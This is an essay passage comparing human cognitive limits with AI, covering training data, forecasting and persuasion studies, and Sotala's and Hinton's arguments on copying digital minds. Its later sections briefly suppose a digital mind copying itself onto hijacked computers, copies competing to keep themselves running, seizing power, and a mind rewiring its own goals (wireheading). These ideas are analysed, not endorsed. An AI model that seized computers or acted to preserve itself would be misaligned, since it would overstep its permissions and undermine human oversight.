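A new theory can make old learning unnecessary, so more knowledge doesn't always mean longer training. Jones and Bruce Weinberg (2011) found that the share of physics laureates who did their prizewinning work by the age of 30 rose until 1923, when it reached 31 per cent, and then fell. Physicists were developing quantum mechanics at the time, and a young physicist could contribute without mastering everything older colleagues knew. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he worked out his version of the theory.

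Young scientists today often wait years for a permanent job or for funding to run their own laboratory, which may also explain some of the delay. If so, universities could shorten it without anyone learning faster. Jones found that the age of great achievement moves closely with the age at which people finish their doctorates. This fits his theory, but it doesn't show how much of a doctorate is necessary.

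### A researcher who lives for a thousand years

A thought experiment can show how much a longer life might add. Suppose a researcher qualifies at 31, keeps the health of a young adult and works until the age of 1,000. The alternative is a chain of equally able researchers who each qualify at 31, work until 65 and hand over to a newly trained successor.

Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026), in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, calculated that if people always had a Swiss 30-year-old's risk of death, half would live at least another 1,759 years, and about two in three would live at least another 1,000. But cells also accumulate mutations, which kill some of them, and the brain and heart can hardly replace the cells they lose. When they added this one form of ageing to their model, the median lifespan fell to between 146 and 194 years. The liver, which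 can replace its cells, would keep working for thousands of years. Their estimate relies on uncertain assumptions about how often a mutation kills a cell, but it suggests that even very successful treatments for other kinds of ageing would leave people far short of 1,000 years.

The long-lived researcher gets no more working time than the chain of successors. Each has one person at work for the same 969 years, because successors train while their predecessors are still working. The long life instead reduces the total time spent on training. The long-lived researcher studies for 31 years, whereas the chain needs more than 28 careers and therefore over 880 years of upbringing and education. Up to retirement, members of the chain work for 34 of their 65 years, or 52 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for the long-lived researcher. The long-lived researcher therefore has about 1.9 times as many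 working years per year of life, although the career is 28 times as long.

The researcher's long memory could matter more than the time saved. Twenty doctorates at five years each would take a century, a tenth of this life, and the researcher could then notice connections that a team of specialists might miss. Jones's theory implies that such breadth has become scarce. Each handover in the chain also loses some skill and judgement, although writing preserves much of what earlier members learned. But most of what the researcher learned in the first century would be out of date by the fifth. They would have to keep studying and abandon ideas on which they had built their reputation.

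The chain has the advantage of variety. If the people in it are not equally able, the best of 28 will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean, and a few exceptional people may produce most of the important work. If so, a long-lived researcher chosen at random would achieve less than the chain. Society could try to give the thousand years to its best scientist, but that wouldn't guarantee a thousand years of great science. Isaac Newton, for example, spent much of his time on alchemy and biblical chronology, and later ran the Royal Mint.

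*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) provides evidence that newcomers matter. Its title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. The researchers identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared their small fields with similar fields whose stars survived. After a death, the star's former collaborators published less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more. These additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

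Many of these authors came from other fields and drew on different earlier research. Few of the stars had had the power to block outsiders directly, for instance by controlling grants or editing journals, so the economists concluded that outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge a respected leader. They also found that newcomers were less likely to enter when the star's collaborators still held influential positions, so a death does not always open up a field.

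This is good evidence that turnover can be valuable, but it doesn't show that death is good for science, because a field might get the same benefit if its leaders retired or changed subjects. The deaths in the study were also premature, and collaborators lost skills they had relied on. The researcher who lives for a thousand years would therefore probably produce more than a chain of equally able successors, especially in work that combines subjects that take years to learn, provided that the researcher changed fields from time to time and didn't discourage anyone else. If the researcher dominated one field for nine centuries, the successors could easily produce more.

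### A lifetime of reading

However long people live, they can read only so fast. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 4 hours a day over 60 years gets through:

250 × 60 × 4 × 365 × 60 ≈ 1.3 billion words

This is far more than most people read. It amounts to about 13,000 books of 100,000 words each, or roughly 1.75 billion tokens at about three-quarters of a word per token. Developers often keep the size of their training data secret, but Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models (2025) on about 36 trillion tokens. That is around 20,000 such lifetimes of reading, processed in a training run that lasts months at most.

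A language model therefore escapes much of the burden of knowledge that comes from reading. It can study medicine, law and dozens of languages without losing working years or having to choose one specialism early on. But much research also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping a delicate experiment running, so reading everything doesn't put a model at the frontier of every field.

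The same comparison shows how inefficiently models learn, since they train on 20,000 times as much text as a devoted reader without understanding things 20,000 times as well. Children learn from even fewer words. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. By then, they can hold a conversation, follow a story and learn a new game from a short explanation. Qwen3's training data contained about 270,000 times as many words.

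The comparison is somewhat unfair to models. Children also see, touch and experiment, and they get answers to their own questions. They start with a brain that evolution has already shaped, whereas a model normally starts with random parameters. A model also learns far more facts than any child, so much of its training text covers things that no child is expected to know. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the winning entries did better on the language tests than some models trained on trillions of words, so machines can evidently learn a good deal about grammar from a childhood's worth of text. The larger gap is probably in learning a new subject or skill from a few examples and then using it reliably in unfamiliar situations.

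The psychologist Tom Griffiths suggests that people may have become efficient learners partly because they have so little time. This efficiency matters most when there is little data to learn from. A model that learns slowly can compensate by training on trillions of words, but not when it has to learn about a new disease from the first twenty cases.

### How long models last

A model doesn't age the way a brain does. Its parameters, also called weights, are stored in a file, and an exact copy will work as well in a century as it does today if someone keeps compatible hardware and software. Hard drives fail, but an operator can copy the file to a new drive first. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive.

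In practice, companies retire commercial models after a few months or years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025. It gave developers access to GPT-4.5 from February to July 2025. Storing a model is cheap, but running one requires expensive chips, and a company can usually serve its customers better by using those chips for a newer model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

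Developers can retire a model without destroying it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of the models it had released publicly for at least as long as the company existed, barring extreme cases. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't fully retire the model, since anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can keep running it. But a preserved model doesn't go on learning by itself, so storing it for a thousand years wouldn't give it the knowledge a researcher could gain by working that long.

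Commercial models are therefore in use for much less time than a scientist's career lasts, though nothing in their design requires this. Developers can retire them early because training a replacement takes months, while a human successor takes about three decades to reach the frontier of research. Rapid replacement may also bring some of the benefits of turnover that Azoulay and colleagues found, but probably fewer than new people bring, because a new model is often trained on much the same text as the one it replaces.

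## Whether tools, writing and cooperation remove the limits

People can preserve knowledge beyond a single career by writing it down, and writing also helps them think. Few people can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it on paper, because at each step they only have to keep a few digits in mind. People can also divide up work that would take one person centuries, and leave long calculations to computers.

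The argument that tools, writing and cooperation remove the limits is probably the most serious objection to the premise that neither biology nor tools can lift them far enough. Most measurements of human limits come from people working alone and without aids, and hardly anyone does science that way. If people with tools can do nearly everything a machine could do, the limits of the unaided brain don't matter much.

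### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argued that some tools are literally parts of the mind. They imagined two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything useful in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes too.

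Clark and Chalmers argue that if a process would count as thinking when it happened inside the head, it also counts as thinking when part of it happens outside. In their example, Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks up the address in his notebook. They think Otto believed the museum was there before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled the address, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They don't count every tool as part of the mind, and would exclude a library book Otto has never opened. The notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, consults it easily, trusts what he finds there and wrote it himself.

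The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in this argument. One is that a device someone always carries, such as a calculator, can be part of the system that does their thinking. The other, which she considers more contentious, is that a particular belief can lie outside the brain.

The argument from biological limits depends on how much a notebook lets people do, not on whether it is part of the mind, since Otto gets to the museum either way. Paper adds storage, which people probably weren't short of, but they still have to find the right page and read it at human speed. Paper also relieves working memory, though it helps much less when people have to see how five variables interact at once.

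### From universal computers to universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes a much stronger claim for tools. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can understand anything that can be understood, a claim known as universality. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single machine can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory.
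2. Deutsch extended this to physics in 1985. He argued that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as anyone likes. Brains are physical systems, and so is any artificial mind.
3. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program by hand. Nothing that a machine can compute is therefore beyond people in principle.
4. People can also create explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch thinks that a mind that can do this at all can do it for anything that has an explanation.
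5. Other minds could therefore be better than human ones only in speed and memory, and people can get more of both from computers.

The third step follows from Turing's result, but the fourth does not. A clerk who runs a program by hand may have no idea what the program is for. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with an imaginary man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word of the language. Similarly, simulating a cleverer mind by hand wouldn't make a person cleverer, even though the simulated mind might understand something. If that mind did 10¹⁸ operations a second, which Sandberg cites as the median estimate for a human brain, a person doing one operation a second would need about 32 billion years to simulate one second of its thought.

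Deutsch therefore needs separate support for the claim that people can explain anything that can be explained. He can point to an impressive record, since people whose ancestors evolved to hunt and gather now explain how stars shine. But people would be unlikely to notice the explanations they can't form, so the record can't show that no such explanations exist. Deutsch also argues that if part of the world were beyond human explanation, everything it affected would be inexplicable too. That seems too strong, because chemists explained a great deal about reactions long before anybody could say why atoms bond.

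If Deutsch is right, Vinge's fast dog is a misleading comparison, because people have already crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and there is no higher one. Turing could prove that computation has such a threshold because he had defined computation precisely. Nobody has defined explaining as precisely, so the corresponding claim about people remains a conjecture.

Even if universality is true, it only rules out minds that can understand things people never could. It allows for a speed superintelligence, because a person may need centuries to understand something that a faster mind grasps in a day. Faster computers don't remove this difference, since they speed up the calculations but not the person's understanding of the result.

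### Questions that may be closed to people

The philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) takes the opposite view. He calls a mind cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that thing. Dogs are closed to the properties of electrons, and McGinn thinks people are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness, though he believes a perfectly natural explanation exists. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) lists free will, the self and meaning among his other examples.

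Noam Chomsky draws a similar line between problems, which people could solve even if they haven't yet, and mysteries, which they never can. Jerry Fodor calls having such limits "epistemic boundedness". All three point out that the brain evolved to help people survive and have children, so it would be lucky if it could also understand everything.

Closure has to come from the mind itself, and it has to be complete and permanent. Nobody can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, but this isn't closure, because an alien with a much better brain couldn't observe it either. A question that people could answer with more time or money also doesn't count.

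Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding: having an accurate theory of something and feeling that a theory makes sense. When astronomers thought the sun went round the earth, their theory made sense to them but was wrong. A theory can also be accurate without feeling as if it makes sense. According to quantum mechanics, a particle can be in two places at once, and perhaps nobody can picture this, but physicists can still write down the equations, use them to predict experiments and check the results.

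When McGinn argues that consciousness is beyond human understanding, he mostly describes how baffling it is, writing for example that "the head spins". Vlerick and Boudry reply that bafflement shows at most that people would find the true theory strange, not that they couldn't discover and test it. The idea that invisible organisms can kill people once seemed absurd too.

This is a good reply to the argument from bafflement, but McGinn has another argument. He suggests that people understand things by breaking them into simple parts that combine according to laws, and that consciousness isn't built from parts of the brain in this way. This argument is about which theories people can form, and Vlerick and Boudry discuss it only in a footnote. They also grant that they haven't shown people can find every truth.

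The comparison with dogs is weaker than it looks, because people can ask how brains produce consciousness, while a dog can't ask what an electron is. But people may not be able to answer every question they can ask, and the truths furthest from human reach might be ones that nobody can ask about.

If Vlerick and Boudry are right, tools could help even with truths that no person can grasp intuitively. A machine might propose a theory that seems absurd to everyone, and scientists could still test its predictions. If the predictions held, they would have a reliable theory without feeling that they understood it.

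### A proof too long to read

A theorem from 2016 shows what this could be like. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) gives a computer proof that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

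There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour those numbers, far too many for any computer to try. The researchers used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a long list of true-or-false conditions. It rules out huge numbers of colourings at once by working out what each choice implies. *The Science of Brute Force*, a later article by Heule and Kullmann, illustrates this with an easier problem, which is to colour the numbers from 1 to 9 so that no three different numbers of the same colour satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*.

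Suppose 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 has to be red, because 1 + 2 = 3, and 4 has to be red, because 1 + 3 = 4. That makes 6 blue, because 2 + 4 = 6. Then 7 and 9 are red, because 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9. But 2 + 7 = 9, and all three are red. This chain eliminates all 128 colourings in which 1 and 3 are blue. Six such cases are enough to eliminate all 512 colourings.

For Pythagorean triples, Heule and colleagues divided the problem into a million cases and then divided each of those again, into billions of smaller ones. The work took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processor cores. The proof fills almost 200 terabytes. At the human rate of 10 bits per second, reading it would take:

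200 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits/byte ÷ 10 bits/s = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ s ≈ 5 million years

This overstates the time somewhat, because the file is repetitive. It compresses to 14 terabytes, which would take about 355,000 years to read. Heule and colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte certificate, from which anyone with enough computing power can reconstruct the proof. Even the certificate would take about 1,700 years to read.

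If all 8 billion people divided the 200-terabyte proof equally, each could finish their share in about five and a half hours. But they would make mistakes, and nobody would understand the whole proof.

A person can follow one small part of it. The number 7,825 belongs to two awkward triples:

5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825²

625² + 7,800² = 7,825²

Every successful colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 one colour and 625 and 7,800 the other. Whichever colour 7,825 gets, it completes a triple of that colour. This explains why the colouring fails at 7,825, but only to someone who already accepts the computer's result for the smaller numbers.

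The example doesn't settle the dispute between Deutsch and McGinn. A schoolchild could learn every concept in the proof, so it isn't a case of cognitive closure. Deutsch could say that people only lack the time to read it. But after 5 million years of reading, someone might know that every case fails without knowing why. Heule and colleagues describe proofs from SAT solvers as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. They leave open whether there is a proof that people could read.

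Someone may still find a readable proof for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. In 2014 a SAT solver settled the first hard case of the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns patterns in sequences of plus and minus ones, and the mathematician Terence Tao proved the general result the following year. But the Pythagorean triples problem may have no short proof. *The Science of Brute Force* calls a truth "alien" if it is short to state but has only enormous proofs.

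Some alien truths may be beyond machines too. With three colours instead of two, people can colour the numbers up to at least 10 million without making all three members of any Pythagorean triple the same colour. Heule and Kullmann think nobody may ever find out whether this eventually becomes impossible. If the only proof were too long for any physical computer, an artificial mind would have no advantage over a human one.

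### Whether people know the theorem is true

Mathematicians normally trust a proof because other mathematicians have read it, but in this case they have to trust programs. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) reduced the trust required by generating the proof again and checking all million cases with a program that had been mathematically proved correct. The checking took 2,608 days of processor time.

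Heule and colleagues' result holds only if they translated the question correctly into true-or-false conditions. A person can check the translation, because the program that does it is only 19 lines long. The main remaining risk is that the hardware or the checker's foundations are faulty, which is probably less likely than several referees overlooking the same mistake in a long article.

Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025) reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers called the proof "the most disgusting proof ever". Heule replies that understanding is "highly overrated" in mathematics and trust is underrated. He points out that no mathematician understands all of mathematics, so they all build on results that others have checked.

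Heule is right that people can know a theorem without having read its proof. Students know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, although very few could follow Wiles's argument. By that standard, people also know the theorem about triples. But some mathematicians understand why Fermat's Last Theorem is true and can use the ideas in its proof to prove other things, while nobody has yet drawn comparable ideas from the 200-terabyte proof about triples.

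Tools have therefore removed the limit on finding out whether the theorem is true, but not on understanding why. The answer alone may be enough for an engineer checking a chip for faults, but it often isn't for a mathematician. A machine that could hold the entire proof in memory wouldn't necessarily understand it better, since there may be no deeper reason to find.

The solver's results depended partly on human work. Heule told Quanta that the mathematicians he worked with on such problems had already thought about them for years, and that he would have got nowhere starting from scratch. The researchers also improved the search for triples itself, cutting its estimated running time from 300,000 hours to 35,000 by adjusting the rules for splitting the problem into cases.

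### People with tools against machines

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that biology doesn't limit human ability. They note that modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate. They attribute the difference to knowledge and technology, including AI. In their view, the power to change one's surroundings is what matters, and people have always used tools to increase it.

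They infer that AI can't be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who work with AI. They accept that machines beat people so easily at chess because people are slow. But they think few real tasks depend on rapid calculation or fast reactions. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow tool for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest.

The historical part of this argument is strong. A person with a library and a computer can do far more than one without, and measuring the brain alone misses nearly all of that difference. But a machine can use the same library and computer, so the comparison should be between people with tools and machines with tools. The machine also doesn't have to read every result at human speed.

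Comparing AI with people who use AI is also odd, because those people can always do at least as well as the AI by copying its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a chess player working with a program can hardly do better than to defer to it. A player who defers wins every game the program would have won, but it would be strange to conclude that the program hasn't surpassed the player. Someone who gets all the answers from a machine may still choose the questions, which is important for who is in control but isn't evidence that human thought contributes much to the answers.

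Narayanan and Kapoor make their view testable with two predictions. Many events are partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would make errors, and they think people are already close to the lowest possible error rate in some fields. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

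### Forecasting in 2026

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its Pro Forecasters, a selected group with good records, still did better than AI. It projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

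The Cup doesn't match the prediction closely. Its questions covered more than geopolitics, and one asked whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The tournament also ranked individual entrants, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expected teams to be especially hard to beat. Luck also plays a large part in who finishes first. If half of the best entrants were AIs and they were no better than the people, an AI would still win about half the time.

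Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and reports that the best human forecasters already use AI to find information. If some of the people in the Cup did so, the AIs competed against people with more than simple tools, which makes the AIs' success more impressive.

In July, a larger comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably matched the best human forecasters on the institute's own set of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if people were already near the limit set by chance, because AI would catch up with them and then stall. But the same result would also appear if AI were on its way to surpassing them. Results from the next year or two should be much more informative.

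The way AI forecasters reached this level already poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. According to *Telling the Future*, the models still have worse judgement than people but make up for it with speed, since they can do a week's research in half an hour. One model read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia, and monitored Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. Forecasting an election doesn't require fast reflexes, but speed can still improve the forecast because a person has time to look at only a few sources.

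AI hasn't shown the same ability on conditional questions, which matter more for policy. A government wants to know what will happen to crime if it cuts police budgets, not just what the crime rate will be. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still thought AI was worse at them than the best human forecasters.

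### Persuasion in 2026

Evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments with nearly 7,000 participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change participants' minds in written conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, talked about it for a median of 14 minutes and then rated it again. The table shows how far each group moved them, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

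| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without restrictions | 13 to 14 |

The human experts had good reasons to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. But Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 275 people individually in the first two experiments, and none did better than the AI average.

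The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short messages at the debaters' pace, so its advantage came from the length and speed of its messages. Without those restrictions, it wrote 294 words in under a second. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, or roughly 34 words a minute. That is much slower than a good typist, so they were probably limited by composing their replies rather than typing them.

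This is unusually direct evidence that slowness can be a binding limit. When the researchers lifted the restrictions on the length and speed of the AI's messages and changed nothing else, its persuasive effect rose from about 9.7 points to nearly 14, or about 1.4 times as much. The AI also made 37 factual claims per conversation instead of 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so some of the gain may have come simply from the AI seeming knowledgeable.

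The result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is irrelevant to most tasks, but it doesn't refute their prediction about persuasion. Changing one's opinion of a policy requires no sacrifice and isn't against one's interests. The fourth experiment came a little closer to testing that prediction by asking participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers by about 7. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, arguing that people often give to charity willingly.

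The human experts also worked without the tools that the prediction allows. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use text written by AI, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A team of canvassers with a file of prepared answers might have closed much of the gap. Nobody has tested such a team, which would be the fairest test of what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

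The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, mostly about ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations four and a half months after the fundraising experiment.

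Persuading someone to hand over their savings is different from changing their view of a policy for a few months. The victim has a strong reason to resist, and friends or a bank may step in. An ethics board probably wouldn't approve an experiment in which participants could lose their savings, so the best evidence on whether AI is better at this than people may have to come from records of fraud.

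## What digital minds gain from copying, sharing and redesign

Tools let people store and calculate far more than their brains allow, but no tool can duplicate an experienced surgeon. Each new surgeon has to grow up and train. If a digital mind could do the same work, a hospital could get another by copying a file. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys the advantages a mind would get from being software. It covers both AI systems and uploads, which are hypothetical human minds transferred to a computer.

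### Copying a trained mind

Raising a child in the United States costs between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, by the estimates Sotala used, and a person usually needs two or even three decades before they can do productive work. A copy of a digital mind needs only a computer to run on. Among such minds, the burden of knowledge would almost disappear, because one could study for years and every copy of it would start with what it had learned.

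The number of copies depends on the hardware available. Sotala estimated that one mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked computers. He assumed that it could take over about 350,000 computers, as many as the largest criminal networks of the time controlled, that each was a hundred times as powerful as a computer of 2012, and that a mind needed only 10¹³ operations a second. If a mind instead needed 10¹⁸, the median estimate Sandberg cites for a brain, all those computers together couldn't run a single copy.

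Copying could also help digital minds work around fatigue. An operator could save an upload while it was rested, run it until it tired and then go back to the saved version. But the saved version wouldn't know anything the tired one had learned since, unless the tired one had left notes.

Sotala also suggests that minds could copy individual skills, as long as the skills are separable. In today's language models they mostly aren't, as shown by catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on a new task damages skills it already had. Developers can, however, train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters for one task, and share it with others, though it normally works only with the model they trained it for.

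### Sharing what the copies learn

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) calls digital computation immortal because the same model can run on any suitable machine and outlast all of them. He calls a system mortal if its knowledge depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware. Brains are mortal in this sense, since a list of all the synaptic strengths in one person's brain would be useless in another brain with different wiring. A mortal system can pass on its knowledge only by letting a younger one imitate its outputs, roughly as a pupil learns from a teacher. Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process".

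A digital mind's knowledge can outlast its hardware because it can be copied to another chip that behaves identically. Getting chips to behave identically takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. Hardware that used its own physical quirks to compute could run on very little power, as brains do, but its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. An engineer who wants a brain's efficiency may therefore have to give up the ability to copy what the system has learned.

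Identical copies can also pool what they learn. Suppose a connection has a strength of 0.50 in two copies of a network, and each copy is trained on different data. Training would raise the strength by 0.04 in one copy and lower it by 0.01 in the other. The average change is an increase of 0.015, so both copies set the connection to 0.515. Doing this for every connection lets each copy benefit somewhat from data it wasn't trained on. Developers train large models in much the same way, with thousands of chips processing different parts of the text.

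Hinton went further in 2025, saying that averaging makes digital systems "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information", according to the abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. A model with a trillion 2-byte parameters takes up 16 trillion bits. A link carrying 100 billion bits a second could send it in under three minutes, and speech at 39 bits a second would convey about 6,000 bits in that time. The link is more than 2 billion times faster, but most of the model's bits would add nothing new to the copy receiving them. Hinton's "millions" is plausible, though nobody has a good way to count the useful bits.

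Averaging works only for copies that have stayed very similar. If one network has learned to detect cats with its first unit and dogs with its second, and another has learned the reverse, averaging them produces two units that respond weakly to both. Because most commercial models don't learn while in use, copies talking to different customers have no changes to average. They can exchange text, as people do, but averaging, which is much faster, happens mainly during training.

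### What people gain from their limits

Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that human intelligence got its character from three limits, one of which is that we cannot copy a brain.

- **Limited time.** A human life contains less than a million hours, so people have to learn from few examples. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. People manage with so little data because they have strong inductive biases, which are whatever influences a learner's conclusions besides the data.
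- **Limited computation.** Each person has one brain and can't add another, so people break hard problems into subgoals and reuse partial solutions.
- **Limited communication.** People can't transfer the contents of their brains directly, so they rely on language and teaching, and on institutions that preserve knowledge from one generation to the next.

The Rubik's cube illustrates the second limit. Computers have found the shortest solution from every position, and it never takes more than 20 moves. But these solutions have so little structure that they amount to a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet and go through recognisable stages, such as completing one side first.

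*Less is More* (Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that the brain's narrow capacity forces it to look for compact rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, each added disc greatly increases the number of possible positions, but the rules stay the same, so someone who has learned them can still play. This is a reasonable account of why people think in abstractions, but it hasn't been tested directly, because nobody can remove a person's limits. Elman's claim that a small memory helps children learn language also seemed reasonable, but other researchers failed to reproduce his result.

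If Griffiths is right, a mind without these limits might be different from a human one rather than simply better. It could solve a problem without finding a pattern it could explain or reuse. The table of shortest solutions beats any person at the ordinary cube but doesn't help with a cube that has four squares along each edge, whereas a person's methods partly carry over. Similarly, Go players have found some moves by AI systems alien because the moves slightly improved the chance of winning much later in the game and served no goal that a person could identify.

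Real machines are more like human minds than this argument suggests. No computer can search every possibility in most hard problems, so machines also benefit from shortcuts and subgoals. Language models learn from text in which people explain things step by step, and can pick up habits of thought that human limits produced. Griffiths adds that some machines, such as a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth, face all three limits. A mind very different from a human one can still do better at every task that matters.

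### Changing the design

A digital mind that could read its own program could try to improve it. Sotala imagines one making thousands of copies of itself, each with a different change. It would test them for a long time and delete those that got worse, an experiment scientists can't do with people.

Better algorithms can speed up computation as much as better hardware does. Computers solved one benchmark production-planning problem about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000. But this was a single well-defined problem, and people found the better algorithms, so it is weak evidence of how much a mind could improve itself.

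Sotala acknowledges that many of the advantages he lists depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. If intelligence is a collection of special tricks, each improvement may have to be found separately. A mind that edits its own motives also risks wireheading, which means changing itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. An upload upset by the deaths of its friends might make itself believe they were still alive, and then have no wish to correct the delusion.

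In a post republished by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher calls the claim that these advantages would be decisive the "Decisive Advantage Thesis". He thinks Sotala makes a fairly strong case for it. His main objection is that the advantages also have to be of the right kind. A program that could copy itself easily might take over most call-centre work without being any better than people at designing minds or seizing power.

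Danaher also doubts that copies would cooperate perfectly, since some self-interest might be useful to any intelligent machine, and even ants in a colony don't cooperate perfectly. Copies with identical goals can still conflict. If every copy's goal is to keep itself running, two copies will compete for the last available computer. Sotala expects designers to avoid this by building minds without self-interest. That may be possible, but copying a mind doesn't remove its self-interest.

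### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and would therefore start an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave this argument explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

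1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. AI+ will follow within decades of the first AI.
3. AI++ will follow within decades of the first AI+.

Therefore AI++ will exist within centuries.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every premise and to the conclusion, to allow for obstacles such as disasters and bans. He defends the first premise with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who plan ahead should be able to produce it faster.

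The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because developers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train for longer. Sexual reproduction isn't, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain isn't either, because a more accurate simulation of an average person would still have average intelligence.

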